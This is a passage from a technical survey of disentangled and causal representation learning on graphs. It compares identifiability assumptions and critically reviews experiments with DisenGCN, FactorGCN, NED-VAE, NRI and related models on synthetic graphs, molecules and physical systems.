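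This result requires many environments, at least eight for two factors with one arrow between them, and the mechanisms must vary across them in sufficiently different ways. According to Ng and colleagues' comparison, several other results based on soft interventions identify only which factors are direct or indirect causes of which others. Others also recover the full causal graph, but they assume a linear or polynomial mixture, or some knowledge of which factors the interventions target.

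### Shared and private factors in multiplex graphs

A multiplex graph has the same nodes in several layers, with one type of relation in each. If the website stored Anna's ties to colleagues and relatives in separate layers, nobody would have to infer each edge's type. One could instead ask which of Anna's characteristics affect all her relationships and which affect only one kind.

Nasiri, Aviyente and Thanou (2026), in *Causality-Driven Disentangled Representation Learning in Multiplex Graphs*, prove a result about this split for their model, CaDeM. They assume that the data in a randomly chosen layer $L$ come from

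$$X_L = q_L(U, V_L, \varepsilon_L)$$

where $U$ contains the shared factors, $V_L$ the factors specific to that layer, and $\varepsilon_L$ noise. The shared factors must be independent of the layer-specific ones. CaDeM computes a common representation $C_L$ and a private one $P_L$, and trains them with three losses. A matching loss makes the common representations of all layers agree. A prediction loss trains the private representation to identify its layer. A "causal" loss makes the same prediction from a private representation combined with a common representation from another graph in the training set, so that the common part becomes useless for the task.

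According to Proposition 1, minimising the prediction loss maximises the mutual information between $P_L$ and the layer number, provided the predictor is flexible enough. According to Proposition 2, the common representation carries no information about the layer once the matching loss is at its minimum, and in the re-paired data it adds no information about the layer beyond what $P_L$ already provides. The re-pairing result is weak because CaDeM draws the common representation independently of the layer, so that representation carries no information about that layer even if the encoder is untrained.

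According to Theorem 1, if all losses reach their global minimum and the encoders are flexible enough, $C_L$ depends only on $U$ and $P_L$ depends only on $V_L$. This would be a valuable guarantee against leakage, but it doesn't guarantee recovery, because a function of $U$ can leave out most of $U$. For example, if node features identify each person, an encoder could give everyone a fixed arbitrary code that is the same in every layer. The matching loss would be zero, but the common representation would contain no information about the shared factors. The theorem also doesn't cover separating several factors within $U$ or within $V_L$.

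For the private part, the proof in the supplement requires $P_L$ to be minimal sufficient for the layer number, meaning that it keeps everything in the data that helps identify the layer and nothing else. The main statement of the theorem omits this assumption. Nasiri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not optimise for it directly, but argue that limited model capacity and the training losses push towards it.

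Taken literally, this assumption is undesirable. If the layer can always be identified from the data, a minimal representation needs to keep only the layer number and would discard everything else about $V_L$. CaDeM's trained representations evidently keep more. In one test on artificial graphs, a single layer's private representation was enough to classify three kinds of dynamics with an F1 score of 0.99, which a layer number could not do. Keeping more makes CaDeM more useful, but it also means that the theorem's premise did not hold in that test.

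### Interventions on cells

*Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (Zhang, Li and Zheleva, 2025) combines a GNN with real interventions. Its model, GraCE-VAE, learns from the gene activity of single cells, some with one or two genes altered by CRISPR. A separate network records which proteins interact and which genes belong to which biological pathways. The GNN encoder uses this network to estimate latent causal variables for each cell. The decoder contains a learned causal graph over these variables, applies the intervention to one of them, and generates the cell's gene activity.

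Zhang and colleagues call their theory "a scope clarification rather than a new identifiability theorem". The identifiability guarantee comes from CMVAE, an earlier model for data without a network. GraCE-VAE changes only the encoder, and identifiability concerns the process that generates the data, so the guarantee carries over if gene activity doesn't depend on the network or the pathway information once the latent variables are known. The guarantee also requires that cells be independent draws within each experiment, that experimenters intervene on every latent variable at least once, and that the interventions have effects that linear combinations of the variables can't hide. CMVAE's own restrictions on the decoder must hold too.

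Under these conditions, the best possible fit identifies the latent causal graph and the target of each intervention, up to an equivalence class. According to Ng and colleagues' table, the earlier result assumes a polynomial mixture and recovers each variable only up to mixing with its direct and indirect causes. The biological network can improve the estimates in practice, but the identifiability of the factors does not depend on it.

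Predictions of unseen double interventions give some support to the causal decoder. GraCE-VAE reached an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.785, against 0.717 for a version with an ordinary decoder and 0.738 for CMVAE. A version of CMVAE that received the pathway information as a plain list scored 0.784, so the graph encoder added almost nothing on this measure. These scores don't measure whether the learned causal graph matches the true one, which is unknown for these cells.

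A social network would rarely meet the same conditions. Each cell is a separate sample and the laboratory chooses which gene to alter, whereas Anna and her contacts form one connected sample, and researchers cannot remove kinship from a randomly chosen part of it.

### Assumptions and the methods that meet them

The table has no separate row for DisenGCN or the models that reuse its routing, because their training objectives don't enforce any of these conditions.

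| Assumption | What one can recover | What stays ambiguous | Graph methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network model with independent, heavy-tailed factors | Every factor | Order and sign | Varimax on suitable blockmodels. DiGGR's prior fits, but its edge model is not linear |
| Non-negative factors, a node with only one factor, and zeros of full rank | That one factor | Scale and position | DiGGR aims for this but never produces exact zeros |
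| Auxiliary variable with enough values, and factors independent given it | Every factor | Order and a transformation of each factor | Not NED-VAE, which has one fixed reference distribution, nor DisenGCN |
| Factors that affect separate coordinates | Every factor, even if correlated | Order and mixing inside a multi-part factor | NED-VAE's node and edge groups, but not its joint group |
| Many environments, with Gaussian noise added to each factor's causes | The full causal graph and the factors | Order and mixing with some direct causes | None of the methods described here |
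| Observed layers, with shared factors independent of private ones and a minimal private part | A split without leakage | Everything inside each part, and how much each part retains | CaDeM, which assumes minimality but does not enforce it |
| Soft interventions on every latent variable, and independent samples | The causal graph and the intervention targets | An equivalence class | GraCE-VAE, if CMVAE's conditions hold and the network does not enter the generative process |

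## Experiments on graphs built from known factors

DisenGCN and the methods that reuse its routing are not guaranteed to recover the true factors, but they might still do so in practice. Researchers can check this by generating a graph from factors they choose and comparing those factors with the ones the trained model learns. Several groups have built such graphs, but not all of them made the comparison.

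### DisenGCN on summed random graphs

To make a graph with $K$ factors, Ma and colleagues added up $K$ random graphs on the same 1,000 nodes. Each random graph divides the nodes into 16 communities and links two nodes with probability $p$ if they share a community and 0.00003 if they don't. In the Anna example, the first random graph might represent 16 employers and the second 16 schools. The sum shows which nodes are linked, but not which random graph a link came from.

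The nodes have no features, so every model receives each node's row of the adjacency matrix instead. The training labels are the true communities, which gives $16K$ classes. Every node belongs to $K$ of them, one per factor. The score is micro-F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model predicts.

| Factors | Links per node from each factor | GCN | GAT | DisenGCN |
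|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 78.78 | 83.77 | 93.84 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 65.73 | 60.89 | 74.68 |
| 8 | 5 | 46.55 | 45.88 | 54.57 |
| 10 | 4 | 37.37 | 36.72 | 43.96 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 24.49 | 24.77 | 28.17 |
| 14 | 2.9 | 18.14 | 20.89 | 23.57 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 16.43 | 19.53 | 21.99 |

GCN is a standard GNN that averages over all neighbours, and GAT learns attention weights for them. DisenGCN beats both in every row. Ma and colleagues note that its lead over the better of the two grows from 12% with four factors to 18% with ten, and they take this as a sign that disentangling matters more when there are more factors. In points, however, the lead shrinks from 10.1 to 6.6 over the same range, and the percentage rises only because the baseline's score falls proportionally more.

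The rows also differ in how many links each factor supplies. Ma and colleagues adjusted $p$ to keep the total at about 40 links per node, so each factor supplies 10 per node when there are four factors and only 2.5 when there are sixteen. The lower rows therefore test how well a model works with sparse evidence as much as how well it separates the factors. For comparison, a model that predicted every label for every node would score about 12.

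### What the scores and the plot leave open

None of these scores compares a channel with a factor. With eight factors there are 128 communities, and the loss treats membership in each one as a separate yes-or-no label, with no information about which 16 communities belong to the same factor. The network could store all the employers in channel 1 and all the schools in channel 2, or it could store two communities from every factor in each channel, so that channel 1 covers the hospital, the mill, two of the schools, and so on. The final layer reads all channels at once, so it could predict the labels from either arrangement.

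Routing could also work with the mixed arrangement, because a colleague from the hospital resembles Anna in whichever channel stores the hospital, and routing would send the colleague to that channel. One factor per channel may still be easier to learn, because each person then has exactly one community in every channel. In the mixed arrangement, a given channel would hold none of a person's eight communities about a third of the time. This is a reason to hope that the learned channels match the factors, but the score can't confirm that they do.

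The correlation plot with its eight diagonal blocks can't confirm that each channel matches one factor either, because it shows only how the learned numbers correlate with each other. Membership in one workplace has a correlation of just −0.07 with membership in another, and none with membership in a school, so the correlations between channels could be close to zero even if each channel stored two communities of every factor.

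In a further test, Ma and colleagues varied the number of channels in a single-layer DisenGCN on a graph with eight factors and found that it did best with about eight channels. This result is more suggestive of a link between channels and factors, but the evidence is indirect. The representation has about 64 numbers in total, so going from eight channels to fourteen also cuts each channel from eight numbers to four, which may itself affect performance.

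Ma and colleagues could have checked directly whether the routing weights for each edge identified the random graph that produced it, but they don't report doing so. Whoever generates the graph knows the source of each edge, and with four factors only about 1.5% of edges have more than one source.

### A rerun with a smaller lead

Guo, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly the same procedure in *Learning Disentangled Graph Convolutional Networks Locally and Globally*, the 2022 journal version of the LGD-GCN paper. They used 60% of the nodes for training and added another baseline, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each node separately, without message passing.

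| Factors | MLP | GCN | DisenGCN | LGD-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.3 | 74.5 (probably 79.5) | 84.1 | 87.2 |
| 6 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 60.4 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 38.2 | 41.4 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| 12 | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.2 | 26.1 |

GCN's micro-F1 score of 74.5 for four factors in the journal version is probably a misprint. The text says DisenGCN improves on GCN by about 5% in this setting, but the improvement over 74.5 would be 13%. In the earlier version of the paper, Guo and colleagues give 74.5 in one table and 79.5 in another for the same setting. The 79.5 figure also fits better with the macro-F1 (the average over classes) of 78.3 in both tables, since micro-F1 is slightly higher than macro-F1 in all the other rows.

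With the corrected figure, DisenGCN leads GCN by 4.6 points at four factors, compared with 15.1 in the original experiment. At eight factors the lead is 3.2 points instead of 8.0. The two groups tuned their models differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy between the experiments, but the size of DisenGCN's advantage is uncertain even on graphs built from known factors.

The MLP reaches 88% to 94% of DisenGCN's score without any message passing. It still uses information from the graph, because its input is the node's list of links, and people in the same community have similar lists. But it never sorts neighbours by the reason for the link, so most of DisenGCN's score on this task doesn't depend on that sorting.

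DisenGCN's lead also depends on how many neighbours it can sort. Guo and colleagues lowered $p$ in the four-factor graph to make it sparser:

| Average number of neighbours | GCN | DisenGCN | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.5 | 84.1 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 75.5 | 79.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 47.2 | 48.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 37.2 | 38.4 | 1.2 |

The journal version tested graphs with as few as three neighbours per node, and at three the lead was about zero. This makes sense for a method that looks for clusters among a node's neighbours, since three neighbours can't form four clusters. It also limits what we can conclude about real data from the dense experiment, because the citation networks researchers usually test these models on have between 2.8 and 4.5 neighbours per node.

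Guo and colleagues also plotted the channel outputs in two dimensions, with one colour per channel. DisenGCN's colours were mixed together, while LGD-GCN's formed separate clusters, which they interpreted as weak and strong disentanglement respectively. But two channels can take the same values and still carry unrelated information, just as two dice show the same six numbers and remain independent. Separate clusters aren't evidence that the channels match real factors either, because LGD-GCN's training loss rewards such clusters, so the plot mostly shows that the training worked as intended.

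*Learning Network Representations with Disentangled Graph Auto-Encoder* uses graphs built the same way in one of its link prediction settings. The task is to restore missing edges, and each edge counts the same regardless of which random graph produced it. A model can therefore do well without attributing any edge to the right factor.

### Edge edit distance and consistency

Yang and colleagues compared learned factors with true ones when they tested FactorGCN. They built graphs from fixed shapes, such as a balanced tree or a small house-shaped graph. The main experiment used four shapes. For each sample, they picked two, added isolated nodes to bring each to 15 nodes, and merged them into one graph. The model had to predict which shapes were present. The dataset contains 20,000 such graphs.

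Each trained model splits a merged graph into factor graphs, and the researchers know what the correct split is. Their first score, edge edit distance, takes three steps:

1. Compare each factor graph with each true shape. Keep only the edges with the highest weights, as many as the true shape has.
2. Count how many edges one would have to add or remove to turn the factor graph into the true shape.
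3. Pair factor graphs with true shapes so that the total count is as low as possible.

For example, suppose the true work graph contains the edges Anna–Ben and Anna–Carla, and the two strongest edges in a factor graph are Anna–Ben and Anna–Dev. Matching the true graph requires removing Anna–Dev and adding Anna–Carla, so the distance is 2.

The pairing in step 3 is redone for each sample, so a model could put colleagues in factor graph 1 and relatives in factor graph 2 for Anna's network, do the reverse for the next network, and still have a distance of zero for both. The second score, consistency, detects this. It is the share of samples in which a true shape is paired with its most frequent factor graph, averaged over all true shapes.

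| Model | Classification (micro-F1) | Edge edit distance (lower is better) | Consistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.940 | – | – |
| GCN | 0.947 | – | – |
| GAT | 0.923 | 12.59 | 0.288 |
| GAT with FactorGCN's discriminator | 0.928 | 12.35 | 0.274 |
| DisenGCN | 0.904 | 10.54 | 0.367 |
| FactorGCN | 0.995 | 10.59 | 0.532 |
| Random | 0.250 | 32.09 | 0.315 |

All the trained models achieve far better distances than the random baseline, so they group edges in a way that resembles the true shapes. FactorGCN and DisenGCN are practically tied, since their distances differ by only 0.05 and each has a standard deviation over 4. Neither splits the graphs cleanly, because these distances are large for merged graphs with only about 26 edges.

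Consistency is much worse, because the same factor graph often represents different shapes in different samples. In FactorGCN, a shape appears in its usual factor graph only about half the time. In DisenGCN, it does so about 37% of the time, which is not much above random. GAT's score of 0.288 is below random, but its scores vary by 0.064 between runs, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

This failure matters for interpretation. Under Moran and Aragam's definition of disentanglement, a model can list the factors in any order, but the order must be the same for all the data. If it changes from graph to graph, an analyst who names factor graph 1 "work" after studying a few networks will often be wrong about the next one. In the experiment, the true shapes can be used to work out which factor is which, but nobody has them for a real network. Yang and colleagues' pictures of factor graphs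 can't show the problem because they include only the best-matching factor graph for each shape.

Even a high consistency score would leave some doubt. Rank the four shapes from A to D, and suppose a model always puts the higher-ranked of the two shapes present in factor graph 1 and the other in factor graph 2. A always lands in factor graph 1 and D always in factor graph 2, while B and C each land in their usual place two-thirds of the time. The consistency score is

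$$\frac{1 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac23 + 1}{4} \approx 0.83$$

which is far above any of the reported results. Yet factor graph 1 contains A in half the samples, B in a third and C in a sixth. The score measures whether a factor has a regular place, much like completeness in DCI, whereas an analyst needs to know whether a place has a regular factor.

The table also shows that models that classify better don't always match the factors better. DisenGCN has the second-best consistency but the worst classification of the trained models, and GCN classifies better than DisenGCN without producing any factor graphs. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of possible shapes to six, FactorGCN's lead in classification nearly vanished (0.813 against 0.809 for the MLP, with a standard deviation of 0.049). They report only classification scores for that experiment, so it doesn't show whether the factor graphs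 got worse as well.

### A reviewer's question

One NeurIPS reviewer observed that training Yang and colleagues' model rewards accuracy and diversity, then asked, "Why do these factors need to be consistent with the groundtruth factors?" Another doubted that the classification loss provides enough signal, and asked why making factor graphs distinguishable should disentangle the factors.

Yang and colleagues replied that their method, like any other disentanglement method, cannot absolutely guarantee a match. They argued that encouraging diverse factors still tends to produce the natural patterns in the input, and cited their edge edit distances as support. For the comparison with other methods, they referred to the paper by Locatello and colleagues that contains the impossibility theorem.

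The concession is right, but the synthetic results give little support to the argument about diversity. DisenGCN reaches the same distance without a discriminator. When Yang and colleagues added the discriminator to GAT, as a third reviewer had suggested, the distance hardly changed and consistency stayed below random. Diversity alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and FactorGCN's better consistency may come from how it scores edges across the whole graph, or from combining that scoring with the discriminator.

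Another reviewer pointed out that merging two shapes can create new ones that aren't on the list of true factors, so the correct split is ambiguous, as it was in the earlier ring of four people. The distance therefore penalizes a model that finds a different but equally valid split. Yang and colleagues accepted that the distances on the synthetic graphs may contain noise from this ambiguity.

### Recovering a graph's size and density

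Stoehr and colleagues tested factors that describe a whole graph. They trained a variational autoencoder with four latent variables on 10,000 random graphs, each with between 1 and 24 nodes and its own probability $p$ of linking any two nodes. On 1,000 new graphs, one variable followed $p$, another followed the number of nodes $n$, and the model left the other two unused. The MIG was 0.62. A perfect score was impossible because a graph with a single node has no pairs to link and so contains no information about $p$.

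This is closer to a real match than anything in the DisenGCN experiments, because the score compares latent variables with the true parameters. Stoehr and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but that is doubtful. They attached a parameter decoder, an extra network that learns to map the latent variables to the generative parameters. It can't learn this mapping without the correct values of $n$ and $p$ as targets. The loss they write down has no term for it, but their description implies that the model received the true factors during training.

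Even then, the extra decoder wouldn't guarantee separate variables. If it takes all the latent variables as input, it can recover $n$ and $p$ from a mixture, just as DisenGCN's last layer can. The data probably also contributes to the one-to-one match. The model treats the adjacency matrix almost like an image, with the nodes sorted into a standard order. Changing $n$ changes the size of the filled area, and changing $p$ changes how densely it is filled. Variational autoencoders often separate such visibly different effects in images.

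The approach works less well for other types of graph. MIG was lower for small-world graphs, which have three parameters. The model also does badly on graphs that grow one node at a time, such as Barabási–Albert graphs, because its decoder is too simple to reproduce them.

In another experiment, Stoehr and colleagues ran a test close to an intervention. They trained the model on graphs in which all nodes shared the same random attribute value, chosen independently of $n$ and $p$. Then they replaced the attributes of some nodes with random values, left the edges unchanged, and recorded which latent variables changed. One variable changed the most, and the two that tracked $n$ and $p$ changed little. A version of MIG for this test, which compares how strongly each variable responds, was 0.335.

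The result is modest but more useful than a correlation, because it shows what happens to the other variables when one aspect of the graph changes. Its main weakness is that the altered graphs are unlike the training graphs, in which all nodes had the same value, so the model may have reacted partly to the unfamiliar pattern and not only to the attribute.

### When two scores disagree

NED-VAE, by Guo and colleagues (a different Guo from LGD-GCN's), has separate latent variables for node, edge and joint factors. They tested it on graphs generated from one factor of each kind. In the simpler dataset, the edge factor $a$ is the probability of a link, and the node factor $b$ is the mean of the nodes' first attribute. Each node's second attribute equals its number of links plus $10c$, where $c$ is the joint factor. The other dataset uses Watts–Strogatz graphs, which are made by linking nodes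 to their neighbours in a ring and then rewiring some of the edges at random.

The table gives two of the four scores. For the first, a linear classifier predicts which factor was held fixed, based on how the latent variables behave. The second is DCI. GraphVAE is an earlier model without the three groups, and NED-IPVAE-I is a variant of NED-VAE that puts extra weight on matching the overall distribution of the latent variables to the reference.

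| Graphs | Model | Fixed-factor accuracy | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | GraphVAE | 79.2% | 0.33 |
| Random | NED-VAE | 97.2% | 0.62 |
| Random | NED-IPVAE-I | 99.7% | 0.73 |
| Watts–Strogatz | GraphVAE | 73.1% | 0.13 |
| Watts–Strogatz | NED-VAE | 100% | 0.16 |
| Watts–Strogatz | NED-IPVAE-I | 99.3% | 0.16 |

On the random graphs, NED-VAE scores better than GraphVAE on both measures. On the Watts–Strogatz graphs, one score is perfect and the other is near the bottom of its scale.

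A small example shows how both can be correct. Rotate Anna's work and family factors by 30 degrees:

$$c_1 = 0.87w + 0.5f, \qquad c_2 = -0.5w + 0.87f$$

If two people have the same $w$ and their values of $f$ differ by 1, $c_1$ differs by 0.5 and $c_2$ by 0.87. If they have the same $f$ and different values of $w$, $c_1$ differs more than $c_2$. The classifier can therefore identify the fixed factor every time from which variable changed more, and this would work even if each variable depended only slightly more on one factor than on the other. DCI gives a high disentanglement score only if each variable is used almost entirely to predict one factor. Here, linear predictors of $w$ and $f$ each split their weights between the two variables in a ratio of about 63 to 37, so the score is only 0.05.

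DCI is the relevant score for testing whether each learned variable represents one generative factor. By that measure, NED-VAE partly succeeded on the random graphs and failed on the Watts–Strogatz graphs, where all its variants scored 0.16 or 0.17.

The random graphs don't quite test the division into node, edge and joint variables, either. In these graphs, $c$ changes only a node attribute, so it is a node factor by the model's own definitions. The link probability $a$ is a joint factor, because it changes the edges and, through the number of links, the second attribute. A model could store each factor in the group that fits its real effects and still not match the researchers' names for the factors. DCI wouldn't show this mismatch, because it doesn't depend on which group a variable belongs to.

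### Shared directions in ordinary GNNs

A network that learns a task well may separate the relevant factors without any special design, provided its representation is large enough. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) tested this on standard GNNs. Superposition means that several features share the same directions in a representation. A direction is a weighted combination of the representation's numbers, such as $w + f$.

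The graphs contain rings of three, four, five or six nodes, connected by short random paths. A network has to predict two labels. The first is positive if the graph has both a triangle and a hexagon, and the second if it has both a square and a pentagon. Each node's only feature is its number of links, so the network has to detect the rings through message passing. Each layer has 16 numbers per node, four times as many as it would need to give each of the four kinds of ring its own number.

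After training, Pertl and colleagues fitted a linear classifier for each kind of ring to predict, from a node's representation, whether the node belongs to one. The classifier's weights give the direction of that feature. The researchers repeated this with 250 random seeds and counted the runs in which at least two of the four directions nearly coincided, meaning they were less than about 26 degrees apart, ignoring sign.

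| Network | Average over nodes | Maximum over nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 78.8% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% |

GIN is a GNN that sums over neighbours and then applies a small neural network. The columns show how the network combines its nodes into one representation of the graph. Features often shared directions in every setting, including in many networks with high accuracy. Spare capacity and high accuracy are therefore not enough to produce separate features.

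Triangles tend to share a direction with squares, and pentagons with hexagons. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to message passing. A few layers of message passing compute combinations of short walks through the graph, and the detectors for rings of similar length have to use many of the same walks. In Anna's network, two generative factors that produce similar local patterns of links might become entangled for the same reason, even if they are socially unrelated.

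Some of the overlap may simply reflect the low threshold for detecting a feature. Pertl and colleagues counted a feature as present if its classifier ranked a random member of the ring above a random non-member at least 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Classifiers for two features can both meet this threshold even if the network has learned only that a node is in some short ring. The network would then have failed to distinguish the two features, rather than storing both in one direction. In either case, nobody could read the two factors from separate parts of the representation.

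Combining the node representations into one for the whole graph undoes much of the sharing. The proportion of GCN runs with nearly coinciding directions fell to 44.9% with averaging and 20.2% with the maximum. For GIN with averaging, it was only 1.1%. So factors that are entangled in the node representations can be fairly well separated in the graph representation, and a test of the node representations doesn't establish how entangled the graph representation is.

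The choice between average and maximum is also an inductive bias about axes. Rotating all the node representations rotates their average in the same way, so averaging gives no reason to prefer one set of axes. The maximum takes the largest value of each number separately across the nodes, so its result depends on the axes. On another dataset, Pertl and colleagues moved gradually from the average towards the maximum and found that features lined up more closely with single numbers. Whether the preferred axes are those of the generative factors depends on the task and the data, as with variational autoencoders.

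None of these networks divides its representation into channels, so the percentages don't apply to DisenGCN or FactorGCN. Training those models on the same graphs would be straightforward and would show whether each channel tracks one kind of ring.

### Graphs that suit the methods

The graphs that Ma and colleagues generate suit routing about as well as any graph could. Every factor links people who are similar, as routing assumes. The factors are independent, equally strong and of the same kind, and almost every edge has a single cause. A town of family firms would violate several of these conditions, because relatives there are often also colleagues. Researchers could break the conditions one at a time, for instance by sending most of one school's pupils to the same employer, and measure when the learned factors stop matching the real ones.

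Because the conditions are so favourable, a failure here is more informative than a success. If a model's channels change meaning between graphs that consist of two fixed shapes, they are unlikely to be stable in a social network. A success would prove that the method can recover such factors from such graphs, but no synthetic experiment can establish that a real network has factors of the same kind.

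Simple methods may also recover the same factors. Each community contains one node in 16, so membership is sparse enough for Varimax, the rotation procedure that Rohe and Zeng analysed. Their theorems don't exactly cover this mixture of exclusive communities and independent factors, but Varimax needs no labels and would be a natural baseline. Neither Ma and colleagues nor the LGD-GCN group included it.

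A rough calculation suggests that Varimax can find the communities without labels for up to about six factors. It starts with principal component analysis, in which a community's strength is about $40/K$, the average number of links its members have to each other. In a graph with 40 links per node, random variation hides anything weaker than about $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. With eight factors, as in the correlation plot, the strength is only 5, so anything DisenGCN learned about the communities in that graph probably came largely from the labels.

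## Tests on molecules and physical systems with known interactions

Chemical bonds and the forces between particles are good test cases for factor recovery because experimenters know them and can withhold them during training. They also come from chemistry or physics rather than from the designer of the method.

### Bond types in molecules

Yang and colleagues tested FactorGCN on ZINC, a dataset of molecules in which atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. The models received each atom's type but not each bond's type, such as single or double, and learned to predict one number for each molecule. The researchers then compared the factor graphs with the true graph of each bond type, using the edge edit distance and consistency score from their tests on synthetic graphs.

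| Model | Prediction error | Edge edit distance (lower is better) | Consistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.503 | – | – |
| GAT | 0.479 | 15.46 | 0.309 |
| DisenGCN | 0.538 | 14.14 | 0.342 |
| FactorGCN | 0.366 | 12.72 | 0.441 |
| GatedGCN, given the bond types | 0.363 | – | – |

FactorGCN is best on both edge scores, but its factor graphs match the bond types only loosely. A bond type appears in its usual factor graph less than half the time. The distances have standard deviations of 5 to 6, and the table has no random baseline for this dataset. As a rough estimate of chance, two factor graphs with random weights would have an expected distance of about 20 for a molecule with 18 single and 7 double bonds, if each bond counts once.

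Here too, prediction error is a poor guide to how well the learned factors match the real ones. FactorGCN predicts almost as well as a model that receives the bond types, but this is weak evidence that it has recovered them, because Yang and colleagues told their reviewers that GIN reached an error of 0.387 without factor graphs or bond types. DisenGCN predicts worse than GAT but has the smaller edge distance.

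The discriminator, which is meant to make the factor graphs differ, contributes little. Yang and colleagues reported in the same reply that removing it raised the distance only from 12.6 to 13.0. This increase is about a quarter of FactorGCN's lead over DisenGCN, so most of the match must come from something else.

One likely source of the match is the prediction task. According to the reply, GatedGCN has an error of 0.437 without bond types and 0.363 with them, so a model can lower its error by telling bonds apart. Atom types are another likely source, because FactorGCN scores an edge from the features of the two atoms at its ends, and these features limit which bonds are possible. Fluorine, for example, forms only single bonds in ordinary organic molecules. Any factor graph that gives high weights to edges with fluorine will therefore pick out single bonds, even if the model has learned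 nothing about bond types. An untrained FactorGCN would be a useful baseline because it would show how much of the match comes from atom types alone.

Yang and colleagues also found that their method worked best with slightly more factor graphs than true bond types. Part of that gain may be an artefact of the edge score, which pairs each bond type with the best available factor graph. With more graphs to choose from, the best match tends to be closer even if all the graphs are random.

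### Inferring interactions from motion

In ZINC, the model receives the bonds between atoms as input. Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, set a harder task. The model receives no edges, only the positions and velocities of several objects over time, and has to infer how each pair interacts.

Neural relational inference (NRI) is a variational autoencoder whose latent variables are edge types. The encoder is a GNN that starts with every object connected to every other. It passes messages among them in several steps, so that it can allow for the influence of third objects, and outputs a probability for each type of interaction between each pair. The decoder then predicts how the objects move. For objects $i$ and $j$ at time $t$, it computes

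$$m_{ij}^t = \sum_k z_{ij,k}\, f_k(x_i^t, x_j^t), \qquad \hat x_j^{t+1} = x_j^t + g\Big(\sum_{i \ne j} m_{ij}^t\Big)$$

where $z_{ij,k}$ is 1 if the edge has type $k$ and 0 otherwise (training uses a smooth approximation). Each type has its own network $f_k$, and $g$ turns the summed messages into a change of state.

A decoder could predict the next time step well without using the edge types, because objects hardly change speed between steps. Kipf and colleagues therefore made the decoder predict ten steps in a row from its own output, so that the errors from ignoring the edge types build up. Using a separate network for each type also makes the types harder to ignore.

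"Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems" tests its model, NRI, on three simulated systems. In the first, a spring connects each pair of objects with probability one half. In the second, charged particles attract or repel each other. The third is the Kuramoto model, in which connected oscillators influence each other's rhythm. Each system has two possible edge types, so random guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

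| System | Objects | Correlation between paths | NRI | Same encoder, trained on the true types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 5 | 52.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Charged particles | 5 | 55.8% | 82.1% | 95.0% |
| Oscillators | 5 | 62.8% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Springs | 10 | 50.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Charged particles | 10 | 51.4% | 70.8% | 94.6% |
| Oscillators | 10 | 59.3% | 75.7% | 97.1% |

The model recovered almost all of the spring interactions without edge labels. The last column helps explain the weaker results. With ten charged particles, the encoder can identify 94.6% of the interactions when trained on the correct edge labels, so the trajectories must contain the information. The unsupervised objective doesn't reward the model enough for extracting it.

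Kipf and colleagues explain this by noting that charged particles that are far apart barely affect each other, so confusing attraction with repulsion adds little prediction error. With five particles, NRI's one-step prediction error was practically the same as that of a decoder given the true graph (0.00105 against 0.00104), although NRI had about 18% of the edges wrong. Over 20 steps, NRI's error was 24% higher than that decoder's.

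Comparing NRI with a version of its decoder that treats all pairs of objects alike gives an estimate of how much the edge types matter. Over 20 steps with five objects, that version's error was about 300 times NRI's for springs, 2.7 times for oscillators and 1.3 times for charged particles. NRI's edge accuracy was also highest for springs, followed by oscillators and then charged particles. Three systems are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a model recovers a hidden relation best when getting it wrong makes the predictions much worse.

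Even with the exact mechanism in the decoder, a model can fail to recover the true interactions. When Kipf and colleagues replaced the learned decoder with the real simulator, accuracy on five charged particles fell from 82.1% to 59.6%, which they attributed to numerical instability in the gradients. The correct edge types still explained the data best, but training couldn't find them.

The human skeleton was a poor graph for predicting the motion of 31 tracked joints in recordings of a person walking. One of the edge types NRI learned mostly linked a hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand. Hands swing in a coordinated rhythm, so each helps to predict the other even though neither pulls the other along. These edges therefore don't represent physical connections.

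### Several interactions at once

Two particles can carry charges and also have a spring between them. NRI gives each pair exactly one type, so it needs a separate type for every combination of interactions, or eight types for three independent interactions. If it gets the spring right but the charge wrong, it still assigns the pair the wrong type.

Webb, Day and colleagues (2019), in *Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems*, instead gave each kind of interaction its own layer of edges, so a pair of particles can have an edge in several layers, as in FactorGCN. They simulated five particles with two or three kinds of interaction and counted a pair as correct only if every interaction was predicted correctly.

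| Model | Two interactions | Three interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| NRI | 89.1% | 57.9% |
| Factorised NRI | 94.0% | 63.3% |
| Simplified factorised NRI | 88.8% | 45.1% |
| Factorised NRI, trained on the true types | 98.3% | 81.8% |

Factorising helps with two interactions. With three, the standard errors are about 6 points, so factorised NRI's lead over NRI is uncertain. Accuracy also differs a lot between interactions. In the three-way test, factorised NRI identified 97.7% of the charge interactions but only 69.2% of the springs with a fixed natural length, where guessing would identify 50%.

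The simplified version replaces the random choice of edge types with continuous weights between 0 and 1. With three interactions, it had the worst edge accuracy of the learned models but the best predictions, with an error over 20 steps 28% lower than factorised NRI's. A researcher who selected models by prediction error would therefore have picked the one with the least accurate edges.

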